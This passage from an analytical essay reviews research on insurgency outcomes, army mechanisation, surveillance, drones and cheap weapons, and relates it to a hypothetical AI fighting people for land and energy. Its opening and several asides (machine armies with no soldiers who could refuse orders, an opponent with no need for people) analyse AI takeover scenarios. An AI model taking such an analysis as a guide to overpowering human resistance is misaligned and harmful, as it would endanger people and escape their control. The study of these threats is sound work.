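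When the stronger side withdraws, the weaker side can still get everything it fought for, as it did in Algeria. But the stronger side can withdraw only if it has somewhere to go and can tolerate the result. A government that loses to rebels at home meets neither condition, which helps to explain why such governments fight for so long. An AI that needed the same land and energy as people might be in a similar position, and would have less reason to stop fighting than France or the United States had.

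Guerrilla war also depends on the enemy's restraint, because guerrillas leave their homes, farms and families within the enemy's reach. In 1900 the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender, and they chose guerrilla war because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps, more than all the soldiers killed on both sides, and the Boers surrendered in 1902. Arreguin-Toft warns that guerrilla war can bring too much harm to the weaker side when the invader is willing to treat civilians this way, or when it aims to destroy the population.

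## Whether machines made armies worse at suppressing insurgents

Stronger sides became less likely to win unequal wars in the twentieth century, even though their weapons improved enormously. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) argues that the weapons were part of the reason, because armies built around vehicles learn too little about the people they are trying to control. If so, a stronger side can increase its lead in firepower and get worse at suppressing insurgents.

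### What the study counted

Lyall and Wilson collected 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. To be included, a war had to cause at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and the rebels had to fight as guerrillas. Arreguin-Toft's list includes both guerrilla and conventional wars. Nearly half of the 286 cases appear in none of the four datasets that Lyall and Wilson started from.

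They recorded the political result for the incumbent rather than the military one:

- In a win, the incumbent destroys the insurgency or ends the war without political concessions, as Britain did against the Boers in 1902.
- In a draw, it grants some of the insurgents' demands. Colombia, for example, let the M-19 guerrillas become a political party in return for disarming.
- In a loss, it grants all or nearly all of them, as the United States did in Vietnam.

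Great powers won 81 percent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40 percent after it. The rate for other states fell similarly, from 80 percent to 33 percent, so the decline can't be due only to something specific to great powers. These percentages count draws as failures, and draws have become more common since the 1960s, so part of the decline consists of compromises in which the insurgents got some but not all of what they fought for.

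### How an army loses touch with the people around it

Until the First World War, most armies got much of their food and fodder from the places where they fought. Soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole supplies from local people. This was often brutal, but it forced soldiers to deal with the population every day. They picked up the language and learned who held power and who was feuding with whom. Officers could then reward or punish the people they intended to, and recruit local fighters against the rebels. Most soldiers were infantry, so armies had plenty of men to watch a district.

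Railways began to change this in the 1870s, because an army with a railway could bring supplies from home. Incumbents used railways in 22 of the 119 wars before the machine age and did somewhat worse in those than in the rest. On a scale where a loss is 0, a draw is 1 and a win is 2, they averaged 1.41 with railways and 1.68 without. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

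Lyall and Wilson date the machine age from the battle of Cambrai in 1917, when Britain combined tanks, aircraft and artillery in one attack. Villages cannot supply tank fuel or spare parts, so mechanised armies bring their own and have less reason to deal with local people. They also have fewer soldiers free to do so. An American M1A2 tank needs a crew of four, and some soldiers must guard the vehicles while others patrol on foot.

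Mechanised units tend to live on large, isolated bases, so villagers who inform on the insurgents have to live among them after the soldiers drive away. Many villagers therefore say nothing, and the army struggles to tell resisters from the people they live among, which is known as the identification problem. It then punishes the wrong people, and once the innocent are in as much danger as the guilty, joining the insurgents may look safer.

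An invented example shows why more force may not help. Suppose that 200 of a district's 10,000 people are insurgents, and that every 30 wrongful arrests produce one new recruit. An army that arrests 1,000 people at random catches about 20 insurgents and creates about 33, so the insurgency grows by about 13. If the army arrests 2,000, that growth roughly doubles. But if tips from local people are good enough that a tenth of those arrested are insurgents, 1,000 arrests remove 100 insurgents and create 30.

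Armies did not go back to the old methods after these defeats. Lyall and Wilson think that industrial states had invested too much in mechanised war to abandon it, and that other states copied them because tanks had become a mark of a modern country. Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen ended up with at least as many armoured vehicles per soldier as Britain or the United States.

### What the regressions found

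Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation in 167 insurgencies after 1917 by dividing the number of soldiers in the incumbent's army by its number of armoured vehicles in the year before the war. They sorted the results into four groups of roughly equal size. Armies in the least mechanised group had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and those in the most mechanised group had 108 or fewer. They estimated how much each factor changed the incumbent's chance of winning when the others stayed the same.

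| Change | Wars covered | Estimated change in the chance of winning (95% interval) | New chance for an incumbent that started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From living off the land to the machine age | 1800–2005 | −89% (−155 to −33) | 15% |
| From the least to the most mechanised group | 1918–2005 | −50% (−89 to −7) | 29% |
| Insurgents gain both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country | 1918–2005 | −87% (−119 to −52) | 17% |
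| Incumbent is a foreign occupier, not a home government | 1918–2005 | −59% (−86 to −27) | 21% |
| Incumbent uses more than 25 helicopters | 1945–2005 | −58% (−92 to −22) | 21% |

Two of the intervals go below −100 percent, but a probability cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The last column is easier to interpret and follows from the regression coefficients. The same coefficients imply that an incumbent with an 80 percent chance of winning before the machine age would have had a 40 percent chance during it, which is close to what happened to the great powers.

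Outside support for the insurgents made a bigger difference than mechanisation, which fits RAND's evidence that supplies are important. Foreign occupiers did worse than home governments only after 1917. Lyall and Wilson suggest this is because nationalism had spread by then.

The incumbent's national power, measured as its share of the world's military and economic resources, predicted victory before 1917 but not reliably afterwards. Mountainous terrain made no detectable difference in either period, although many writers think it helps guerrillas. After 1945 incumbents did somewhat worse where people spoke more languages. This fits the argument about information, since an army finds it harder to tell insurgents from civilians when it has to question people in several languages.

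Much else changed after 1917, and MacDonald attributes the decline to changes in colonial politics rather than in armies. Comparing the two eras can't rule that out. Stronger evidence comes from comparing armies within the same decade, where the more mechanised ones still did worse. This result held when Lyall and Wilson allowed for differences between regions, for unusually successful or unsuccessful countries and for newly independent states.

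The effect of mechanisation could be anything from very large to almost nothing, since its interval runs from −89 to −7 percent. The measure of mechanisation also describes a country's whole army rather than the units it sent to the war. Incumbents that used helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. This result is even harder to interpret, because governments may send helicopters mainly to large wars that are already going badly.

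The choice of cases may also make mechanised armies look worse than they are. The study includes only rebels who fought as guerrillas and lasted long enough for at least 1,000 people to die in battle. It therefore leaves out any revolt that tanks quickly crushed in open battle or discouraged from starting. Vehicles may also help a government force its opponents into guerrilla war, which RAND found a government must do before it can win.

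### Two American divisions in northern Iraq

Country-level statistics cannot show whether mechanised units learn less, so Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanised unit in the US Army, while the 101st Air Assault Division was one of the least mechanised.

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
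|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| People in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Daily patrols | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Daily arrests | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th Infantry Division covers a larger task force of 35,000 soldiers, so the gap in patrols per soldier was wider than it looks.

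The 101st's patrols handed out the number of an anonymous telephone line, and weekly tips from local people rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 in January 2004. The division used the tips to plan raids on particular people and weapons stores. The 4th Infantry Division often could not identify the people it was looking for, and the Army's inspector general found that it was "grabbing whole villages". Its soldiers also took relatives of suspected insurgents hostage.

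The 101st recorded about five attacks a day, compared with an average of about 25 for American divisions in Iraq. The 4th Infantry Division recorded more than any other, and attacks in its area rose as they fell in the 101st's. A river divided the small city of Sharqat between the two divisions. The 101st regularly patrolled the eastern half on foot, while the 4th Infantry Division occasionally drove through the western half. As disorder grew in the west, the mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over the whole city, but the occupation authorities refused.

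Comparing two divisions from the same army in the same war rules out many explanations, such as differences in war aims or national wealth, but it does not isolate the effect of mechanisation, because the divisions operated in different areas. The 4th Infantry Division's area included Tikrit, the home of Saddam Hussein and many of his generals, and part of the boundary between Sunni and Shia Iraq. The 101st had about 70,000 Kurdish fighters in its area, and Kurds had mostly welcomed the invasion. Some of the 4th's extra arrests may also have been a response to the extra attacks, not their cause.

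The divisions also had different commanders. David Petraeus of the 101st organised jobs programmes and regular meetings with tribal leaders, and he might have done the same in a division with more tanks. Other divisions in Iraq at the time fit the theory less well. The mechanised 1st Armored Division used similar methods in Baghdad, while the lighter 82nd Airborne was slow to adopt them.

The 101st had more helicopters than the other division, 161 to 96, and Lyall and Wilson themselves treat helicopters as a sign of mechanisation in their statistics on countries. The calm in the 101st's area did not last long. A much smaller force replaced the division early in 2004, and that November insurgents overran police stations across Mosul, the area's largest city. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive, which seems right. It is good evidence that soldiers on foot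 learn more, but weaker evidence that a division's vehicles determine how its soldiers behave.

### What later studies measured

Caverley and Sechser (2017), in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, found that civil wars last longer when the government's army is more mechanised. Their explanation is similar to Lyall and Wilson's: an army that can't identify its enemies must either use violence indiscriminately, and lose the population's support, or leave many of those enemies alone.

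RAND's cases showed that a longer war does not necessarily end in defeat. The finding about duration is more directly relevant to cost than to outcome, since a long war is usually expensive for both sides, whoever wins.

*Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?* (Van Wie and Walden, 2023) examined whether mechanised forces harm more civilians, using monthly data on American and British units in each Iraqi district from 2004 to 2008. Mechanised units accidentally killed or injured significantly fewer civilians than units on foot. Soldiers caught in the open are more likely to fire back at once or to call in artillery or aircraft. Soldiers in armoured vehicles have more accurate guns and can take longer to decide whether to shoot, though the extra time helps civilians only if the soldiers want to be careful.

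*Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, by the US Army infantry officer Ryan Van Wie, describes a mechanised force's success in the Iraqi city of Ramadi. Insurgents controlled most of the city when an American armoured brigade arrived in 2006, and they were making nearly 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks to drive them out, then set up 12 outposts around the city, sent more patrols out on foot and used local information to find the insurgents who remained. Violence fell steadily over the next nine months.

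Van Wie concludes that how a unit operates matters more than what vehicles it has. Ramadi is evidence that armoured units can adapt. It also supports Lyall and Wilson's account of why they need to adapt, because the brigade found the remaining insurgents with help from local people and soldiers on foot. Local Sunni tribes were turning against al-Qaeda at the time, so the brigade wasn't solely responsible for the success.

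Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, tracked civil conflicts around the world from 1989 to 2016 to see whether the two sides deliberately killed more civilians as the government's army became more mechanised. He compared an army with no armoured vehicles with one that had about five for every 100 soldiers, a higher ratio than in roughly nine-tenths of the armies.

Government forces killed an estimated 80 or so fewer civilians a year, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Mehrl also found no link with the number of civilians killed in combat. Rebels killed 190 more civilians a year by one estimate and 590 more by another. He thinks rebels who are losing ground use violence to get supplies and to stop people from helping the government.

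Mehrl explains the government result as two effects cancelling out. Mechanised forces know less about whom to target, but they look more likely to win, so more civilians cooperate without being forced. His result is compatible with this explanation, but it would look the same if neither effect existed. His count of deaths also leaves out much of the harm that Lyall and Wilson describe. The 4th Infantry Division, for example, alienated Iraqis largely through arrests, hostage-taking and armoured patrols that pushed their way through traffic.

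None of these studies overturns the original result about who wins, because they measured how long wars lasted or how much civilians were harmed. Between 1918 and 2005, more mechanised armies had a worse record against guerrillas. The explanation for this has held up less well. There is good evidence that armies need local information and that soldiers on foot are better at getting it, but little evidence that vehicles make an army kill more civilians. Even an army with many vehicles can also send its soldiers out on foot.

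### More firepower without more information

Mechanisation is a poor measure of the capability gap. In Lyall and Wilson's data, it has almost no correlation with national power (0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match), because many poor states bought large numbers of tanks. So their main result on mechanisation does not show that stronger states do worse. Their separate result on national power, which is more relevant to a widening gap, is that after 1917 states with a larger share of the world's resources were not reliably better at defeating insurgents.

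The likely reason is that armies became much better at destroying targets but not much better at finding them. A tank regiment can beat almost any guerrilla band that stands and fights, but more firepower helps little if the regiment doesn't know where the guerrillas are. Mehrl and Thurner (2019) found that when weak rebels avoid open combat, additional government arms imports have no effect on the number of casualties.

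Lyall and Wilson suggest, but do not test, that repeated failure may make governments less willing to intervene abroad, which would be a form of deterrence.

Their comparison in Iraq also suggests that suppressing insurgents effectively can mean losing more soldiers. The 101st lost more than twice as many as the 4th Infantry Division, and Lyall and Wilson think this was partly because of how it got its better information. Either approach helps the weaker side, because an occupier that keeps its soldiers behind armour learns little and is less effective, while one that sends them out on foot loses more of them.

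An occupier can avoid this choice if it doesn't care whom it kills. Lyall and Wilson note that frustrated states often resort to mass killing when they can't tell insurgents from civilians. Chae (2025), in *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, argues that weak armies find it harder to be selective, but that a government that wants to harm civilians can do more harm with a strong army.

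An army could also avoid this problem with machines that identify resisters themselves. Lyall and Wilson wrote in 2009 that no technology could replace the local knowledge soldiers gained on foot, but they based this on interviews with soldiers, and their data end in 2005. The vehicles they counted carried soldiers and weapons, but people still had to identify the enemy. If machines can do that too, an army can replace its infantry without losing information and patrol a hostile city without risking soldiers' lives.

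## Whether phones, drones and surveillance favour the stronger side

Phones, drones and cameras may help an army tell guerrillas from civilians. Phones leave records of where people go and whom they call, and a drone can watch a road for hours without a soldier being there. But the weaker side can use phones to organise, and it can now buy drones so cheap that it can afford to lose thousands of them.

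### Phones in Iraq and in Africa

At the start of 2004, less than a tenth of Iraqis lived within range of a mobile phone tower. Companies then built a national network during an insurgency. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword*, used this expansion to test which side phones helped. They had the locations and start dates of 2,416 towers, and American military records of 168,730 attacks on coalition and Iraqi government forces.

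In a month-by-month comparison of 63 districts, a district that gained about two extra phone towers had about one fewer attack the next month, a fall of 10 percent. The effect faded after two months and was only weakly significant in the strictest version of the test.

The comparison of individual towers is more convincing. Attacks dropped by about 40 percent around towers that brought coverage to new places, but not around towers that added capacity where people already had coverage. If companies had just been good at guessing where violence was about to decline, attacks should have dropped around both kinds.

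Shapiro and Weidmann think the main reason is that phones made informing safer. A villager could report a bomb from home without meeting a soldier. The army could also track insurgents' phones, but that mostly leads to senior people who may be far away, so it would not explain a drop in attacks right around each tower. The effect was largest in Sunni districts, where informing was most dangerous. Roadside bombings fell clearly, even though insurgents could use phones to set off the bombs. Mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from somewhere else, did not fall. A tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000, so towers were a cheap way to recover some of the information that armies lose when they stay in their vehicles.

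Iraqi insurgents seem to have misjudged which side phones helped. They spared the phone network and threatened companies that were slow to extend it. The Taliban, by contrast, made companies switch off their towers at night so that villagers couldn't call in tips.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, found the opposite in Africa. They divided the continent into 10,674 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and checked whether squares with phone coverage in 2007 were more likely to have organised violence in 2008. They allowed for population, income, terrain, distance from the capital and earlier conflict. A typical square without coverage had about a 1 percent chance of violence. Coverage raised that chance by 0.5 to 3 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. They argue that phones helped rebel leaders coordinate scattered groups, check that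 members were doing their share and keep in touch with supporters.

Some of this difference may come from the data. The African figures rely largely on news reports, and journalists hear about more attacks in places where people have phones. Shapiro and Weidmann raise this objection, though they calculate that the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole result. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that the effect was weaker far from capitals, where missing reports should have made it look stronger. Weidmann later compared press reports from Afghanistan with military records and found that the press was more likely to report an attack where there was phone coverage. Bailard (2015) re-examined the African pattern by ethnic group instead of by square and found only mixed support for two explanations of why phones would lead to conflict.

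If both findings are right, they most likely differ because the governments did. Phones make it easier for rebels to coordinate and for civilians to inform on them, and Shapiro and Siegel argue in *Coordination and security* that which effect is stronger varies from war to war. Tips help only an army that can act on them. American troops in Iraq could, but many African governments had few means of doing so. Phones may therefore strengthen armies that are already capable and weaken those that are not. That would widen the gap where the army is already much stronger than the rebels and narrow it where the army is only slightly stronger. Neither study tests this directly.

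Tips also require people who want to give them. Many Iraqis disliked the insurgents enough to make a safe phone call, though not enough to join the police. An invader that nearly everyone hated would gain much less from a phone network.

### The effect of being hunted

The United States used drones against militants in Pakistan's tribal areas, where it had no open military presence and lost no pilots. In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, Johnston and Sarbahi compared the area's seven districts week by week from 2007 to 2011. The districts averaged 0.88 militant attacks a week over the whole period and 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. Attacks in those weeks also killed and injured fewer people. They treat the timing of strikes as largely random from week to week, because cloud, the supply of aircraft and officials' work schedules affected it. They found no basis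 for concluding that the effect outlasted the week of the strike.

Most of the benefit of the American drone programme may have come from watching militants rather than killing them. Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimate that the programme reduced insurgent attacks by 9 to 13 a month in an area that had suffered about 21 a month before it began. The strikes did too little damage to explain this drop. Insurgents who feared a strike moved around less, stopped communicating freely and began to distrust each other.

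Killing leaders may even have increased violence. Political Science Now's *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism* describes economist Anouk Rigterink's study of 137 strikes aimed at individual leaders. Whether a strike hit or missed was mostly luck, so she could compare groups that had lost a leader with groups that had nearly lost one. In three of the six months after a successful strike, the groups that had lost a leader carried out 48 to 70 percent more attacks. New leaders probably found it harder to control their men.

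If surveillance restrains the weaker side mainly by making its fighters afraid of being found, the stronger side has to keep watching. American strikes in Pakistan became rare after 2018. By 2024 militant violence there was at its worst in about a decade, although the Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan had also helped the militants.

Civilians fear drones too, and some leave after a strike. *Hidden Costs of Precision* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2026) describes research that used phone records to follow people near 74 American strikes in Yemen between 2010 and 2012. About 5 percent left the area within a day, compared with 1.7 percent after five other major attacks, including bombings and a factory explosion. Over a fifth of those who left were still away a month later. People fled even when a strike killed no civilians. An occupier that needed local people to work, pay taxes or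 inform would lose some of that help each time people fled.

Drones also weaken the pressure at home that Mack described, because a government that loses only machines can fight much longer before voters object.

### Governments that know who opposes them

A government has even better information about people who live under its own police. During the civil war, Syria's government could leave the internet on to read what people wrote, or cut it off to stop its opponents from organising. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes, 2020) finds that the government's violence was more targeted where people had internet access than where the government restricted it. But in an early estimate (Gohdes, 2014), only about one killing in four was targeted even where the internet was fully accessible.

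Surveillance can also reduce what a government has to offer its people. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) starts with a dictator who can't tell which citizens are committed opponents, and so has to spend money on everyone to give moderates little reason to join a revolt. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than spending on everyone.

Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield, a national police system of databases, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. It reached some counties earlier than others. In counties that had the first phase, spending on public security rose by 3.6 to 11.6 percent relative to the others, and spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly. Political arrests nearly doubled in counties that got the cameras, but they had been rare, averaging about one per county every eight years.

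This fits the bargaining model, since a population that could cause less trouble got less in peacetime. The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most dissidents by then, or that the rest may have learned to hide.

Facial recognition seems to have worked in a similar way. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more of it after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The study used records of 9,267 incidents and nearly 3 million government contracts (ScienceBlog, *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*). Suppression is usually a burden on the stronger side, but here it also helped to build an industry, because the purchases helped the companies to innovate (MIT News, *How AI-tocracy emerges*).

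People may adapt to being watched. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters, partly because they also watch each other. The effect weakens as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. Chen and Zhan (2025) propose in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* that people's reactions depend on both how intrusive a measure is and whether they know the state intends to control them with it. But the Chinese state has governed these people for decades, and most of them were not trying to overthrow it. An army that had just invaded a country would not have a government's records on the population unless it captured them. The Taliban captured such records in 2021, along with biometric devices, from systems that the Americans and the Afghan government had built.

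### Why fewer protest movements succeed

Mass movements have become less successful during the same period. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has collected data on campaigns to overthrow governments or expel occupiers since 1900. Most of the nonviolent campaigns in the 1990s succeeded. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports that since 2010 fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded. *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a page from Harvard's Ash Center, where Chenoweth works, reports that since 2010 governments have defeated about 90 percent of mass movements that demand democracy.

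Surveillance is only one possible reason for the decline. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date its start to 2001, before most people had smartphones and long before police could recognise faces automatically. They also find that violence by some protesters has become more common. Peace Science Digest lists other explanations from Chenoweth's work: governments have become better at keeping elites and soldiers loyal, at dividing their opponents and at presenting themselves as legitimate, and many new movements have little training in nonviolent methods.

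The movements have also become smaller. By Chenoweth's count, the average nonviolent campaign at its peak involved about 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 percent in the 2010s. Social media may be part of the reason, because it lets organisers gather a large crowd within days without first building the organisation they would need for a long strike.

Some movements still win quickly. In August 2024 protesters drove out Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, although her government had cut off the internet and its forces had killed hundreds of people. The army refused to go on shooting. In Nepal in September 2025, the government banned most social media, and the prime minister resigned within a week. Iran's security forces stayed loyal when protests spread in January 2026. The government shut down the internet, and by its own count more than 3,000 people died. In all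 three countries, the soldiers' actions mattered more than control of the network, and a force of machines would have no soldiers who could refuse an order.

### Systems that pick targets

Software might make informers unnecessary by identifying fighters from their phone records and movements. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to do this in Gaza. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army checked a sample and found that about 10 percent were mistakes, which would mean up to about 3,700 people if that rate held for everyone marked. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

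Even a 10 percent share of innocent people among those marked is hard to achieve when fighters are a small part of the population. Suppose 5,000 of a region's million adults are fighters. A system that recognises 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 percent of everyone else will mark 4,500 fighters and 9,950 other people, so more than two-thirds of those it marks will be innocent. To get that share down to 10 percent, the system must mark no more than about one innocent person in 2,000.

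Armies seldom publish error rates for such systems. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers correctly identified tanks in images 84 percent of the time, while the army's Maven system was right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Newer systems are no doubt much better at identifying tanks. But resisters can be harder to identify than tanks, because they may look and behave like everyone else until they act.

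Gaza is probably the hardest test so far of whether a population can hide anything from a technically superior army. The territory is about 40 kilometres long, and Israel had watched it for years, but Hamas kept its people in tunnels and sent messages by courier. Israeli troops rescued only eight living hostages in two years of war, and the last living ones came home under an agreement in October 2025. A routine patrol killed the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar in 2024 without knowing he was there. After the ceasefire, Hamas took back control of the areas Israeli troops had left.

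Better information did not make the war precise either. The Guardian and +972 reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so about 17 percent of the dead were fighters the army could name. The army disputed the figures. The proportion reflects both how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept and mistakes about who was a fighter.

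Giving up phones does not always protect the weaker side. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, switched many of its members to pagers because Israel could track phones. Israeli agents had secretly supplied those pagers and hidden explosives inside them. In September 2024 Israel blew up thousands of pagers and radios over two days, killing dozens of people and injuring about 3,000. It killed Hezbollah's leader ten days after the first explosions, and that November Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire on poor terms.

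### What cheap weapons cost the stronger side

Weaker sides have gained most from cheap drones and missiles, which can destroy much more expensive equipment or force an enemy to fire expensive missiles at them. These cost comparisons are approximate.

| Weapon | Cost | What it attacks or what the defender fires at it | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Ukrainian attack drone | $500 | Modern Russian tank | $4 million | 8,000 to 1 |
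| Ukrainian Magura sea drone | $250,000 | Russian patrol ship | $65 million | 260 to 1 |
| Cheapest Houthi attack drone | $2,000 | American SM-2 interceptor | $2.1 million | 1,050 to 1 |
| Russian Geran long-range drone | $35,000 | Patriot interceptor | $4 million | 114 to 1 |

The price ratios exaggerate the advantage of cheap weapons, because most of them miss. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 30 percent arrive and destroying a tank takes five hits, Ukraine needs about 17 drones. Together they cost about $8,300, still only a five-hundredth of the tank's price.

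A $2.1 million interceptor is worth its price if it saves a $2 billion destroyer. The American economy is also roughly 1,500 times as large as Yemen's, so the Houthis have to make the United States spend about 1,000 times as much as they do, or $2 million for every $2,000, just for each side to use up a similar share of its economy.

Missile production can limit the stronger side before money does. In the first 15 months of the Red Sea fighting, the US Navy fired about 80 of its more advanced SM-6 missiles, while the manufacturer was making only about 125 a year.

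The last row of the table shows that stronger sides can buy cheap weapons too. Iran designed the Geran drone, and Russia now builds it in large numbers. In one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 800 drones at Ukraine.

### Ukraine

Before it invaded Ukraine, Russia had an advantage of about 8 to 1 by Arreguin-Toft's measure, so the war counts as unequal, though not extremely so. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated that by the end of 2025, after almost four years of fighting, Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties, including as many as 325,000 dead. The Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers in Afghanistan before it left.

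Drones caused most of the losses in the later part of the war in Ukraine. They made it dangerous to move vehicles or groups of soldiers within about 15 kilometres of the front, which hurts an attacker more than a defender who is dug in. Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. The effect was greater at sea. Ukraine had almost no navy, but its missiles and sea drones destroyed or damaged about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and drove most of the rest away from Crimea. Ukraine could then export grain by sea without Russia's consent. Deterrence theory calls this denial, because Russia could no longer land troops or enforce a blockade in the western Black Sea.

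On land, heavy losses did not make Russia stop. Its government had made the war central to its own survival, paid recruits well and punished open opposition.

Russia also caught up. From 2024 it used drones controlled through a thin optical fibre instead of by radio, so Ukraine couldn't jam them. A new Russian drone unit, Rubicon, attacked the supply road to the part of Russia's Kursk region that Ukraine had seized. Ukraine lost nearly all of that territory in March 2025. Ukrainian engineers have added software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight after it loses its signal. The same American institute reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent.

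### Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and shot protesters. Many young people then took up arms. They had few weapons at first, and some made their own guns. They also learned to drop bombs from commercial drones, including models made for spraying crops. In October 2023 three armed groups from ethnic minorities began a joint offensive in the north, in which drones played an important role. They captured dozens of towns, and in August 2024 they took Lashio, where the army had a regional command headquarters. A BBC study that December found that the army fully controlled only 21 percent of the country.

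The army then bought thousands of drones, mostly from China, along with equipment to jam its opponents' drones. It also began to conscript young men. China wanted its border trade back, so it closed crossings and pressured the groups that lived along them. In April 2025 one group handed Lashio back to the army without a fight. The army recaptured several other towns that year, and another group agreed to a ceasefire in October. In December 2025 and January 2026, the government held elections that excluded the main opposition party, and the army's party won.

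The resistance had not been defeated and still held much of the countryside, but its advantage in drones lasted only about a year. It lost that advantage because the army could buy more of the same technology and because the resistance's supplies came through a country that wanted the fighting to stop.

### The Red Sea

The Houthis, who control northwestern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in November 2023 and said they were acting in support of Gaza. They had no real navy and used drones, missiles and small boats. Most of the world's large carriers sent their ships around Africa instead of through the Suez Canal, where traffic fell by about half.

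On 15 March 2025 the United States began a much heavier bombing campaign against the Houthis. President Trump's advisers had discussed the plans in a group chat, which became public because an official had accidentally added a journalist to it. Vice President J.D. Vance wrote that only 3 percent of American trade went through the Suez Canal. He worried about oil prices and suggested waiting a month. At least one leader therefore doubted that the stakes justified the costs, but the government attacked anyway.

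American forces struck more than 1,000 Houthi targets in just over seven weeks, in a campaign that cost over $1 billion. The Houthis shot down seven Reaper drones worth about $30 million each, and two American fighter jets fell into the sea from an aircraft carrier. On 6 May Trump announced a truce, mediated by Oman, under which the Houthis would stop attacking American ships and the United States would stop bombing. The agreement did not protect Israel or other countries' shipping, and in July the Houthis sank two more merchant ships.

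The Houthis kept their territory and most of their freedom to attack others, while the United States secured safety for its own ships. The bombing killed many Yemenis and dozens of African migrants in a detention centre. Houthi resistance helped to end the campaign, but the prospect of that resistance had not prevented it. Nor did the resistance permanently end American attacks. The Irregular Warfare Initiative reported in 2026 that the United States had been linked to a continuing campaign of strikes against the Houthis, with the loss of as many as 16 drones in twelve months.

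### Suppliers and time to adapt

Surveillance has worked best for a stronger side on ground it already controls, where it runs the phone network and can arrest people. Cheap weapons have helped weaker sides most when the enemy has to move tanks or ships into places the weaker side still holds. Conquest may therefore be harder than it used to be, but controlling the population afterwards may be easier. A stronger side that expected its invasion to succeed would then have less reason to fear later resistance than France or the United States once had.

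The weaker side has relied heavily on outsiders for its gains. Ukraine assembles its own drones, but many of the motors, batteries and magnets come from China, which also sells parts to Russia. When the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, Ukrainian forces were less able to find distant targets. The Houthis depend on Iran for the more advanced parts of their missiles. In July 2025 their Yemeni opponents intercepted about 750 tons of Iranian weapons bound for the Houthis.

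Stronger sides can also lose access to a supplier's services. Israeli intelligence stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers until September 2025, when the company withdrew some of its services after press reports about the recordings. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off satellite internet terminals that Russian troops were using without permission, and Russian units had trouble communicating. Weaker sides have usually had fewer alternatives when a supplier withdrew.

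They also needed time. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces for eight years before the full invasion, and it took roughly another two to make drones its main weapon. Myanmar's resistance fought for more than two years before its major offensive. The Houthis had already survived years of Saudi bombing. All of them learned during wars in which the stronger side was slow, distracted or unwilling to use everything it had. In Ukraine, each new drone or jammer now gives its users an advantage for only a few months before the other side develops a countermeasure. An opponent that could develop one in days and build it at once would leave the weaker side very little time to use its cheap weapons effectively.

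## Whether the stronger side needs the people it suppresses

Most of the stronger sides that gave up against determined resistance wanted something from the people they were fighting. France wanted Algerians to work, pay taxes and accept French rule. The United States wanted the South Vietnamese to support a friendly government. Killing people makes it impossible to get these things from them, and the survivors can withhold them for as long as they are willing to suffer. A side that only wants land or minerals does not have this problem, so past resistance may be a poor guide to how an opponent with no use for people would behave.

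### What force can take and what it can't

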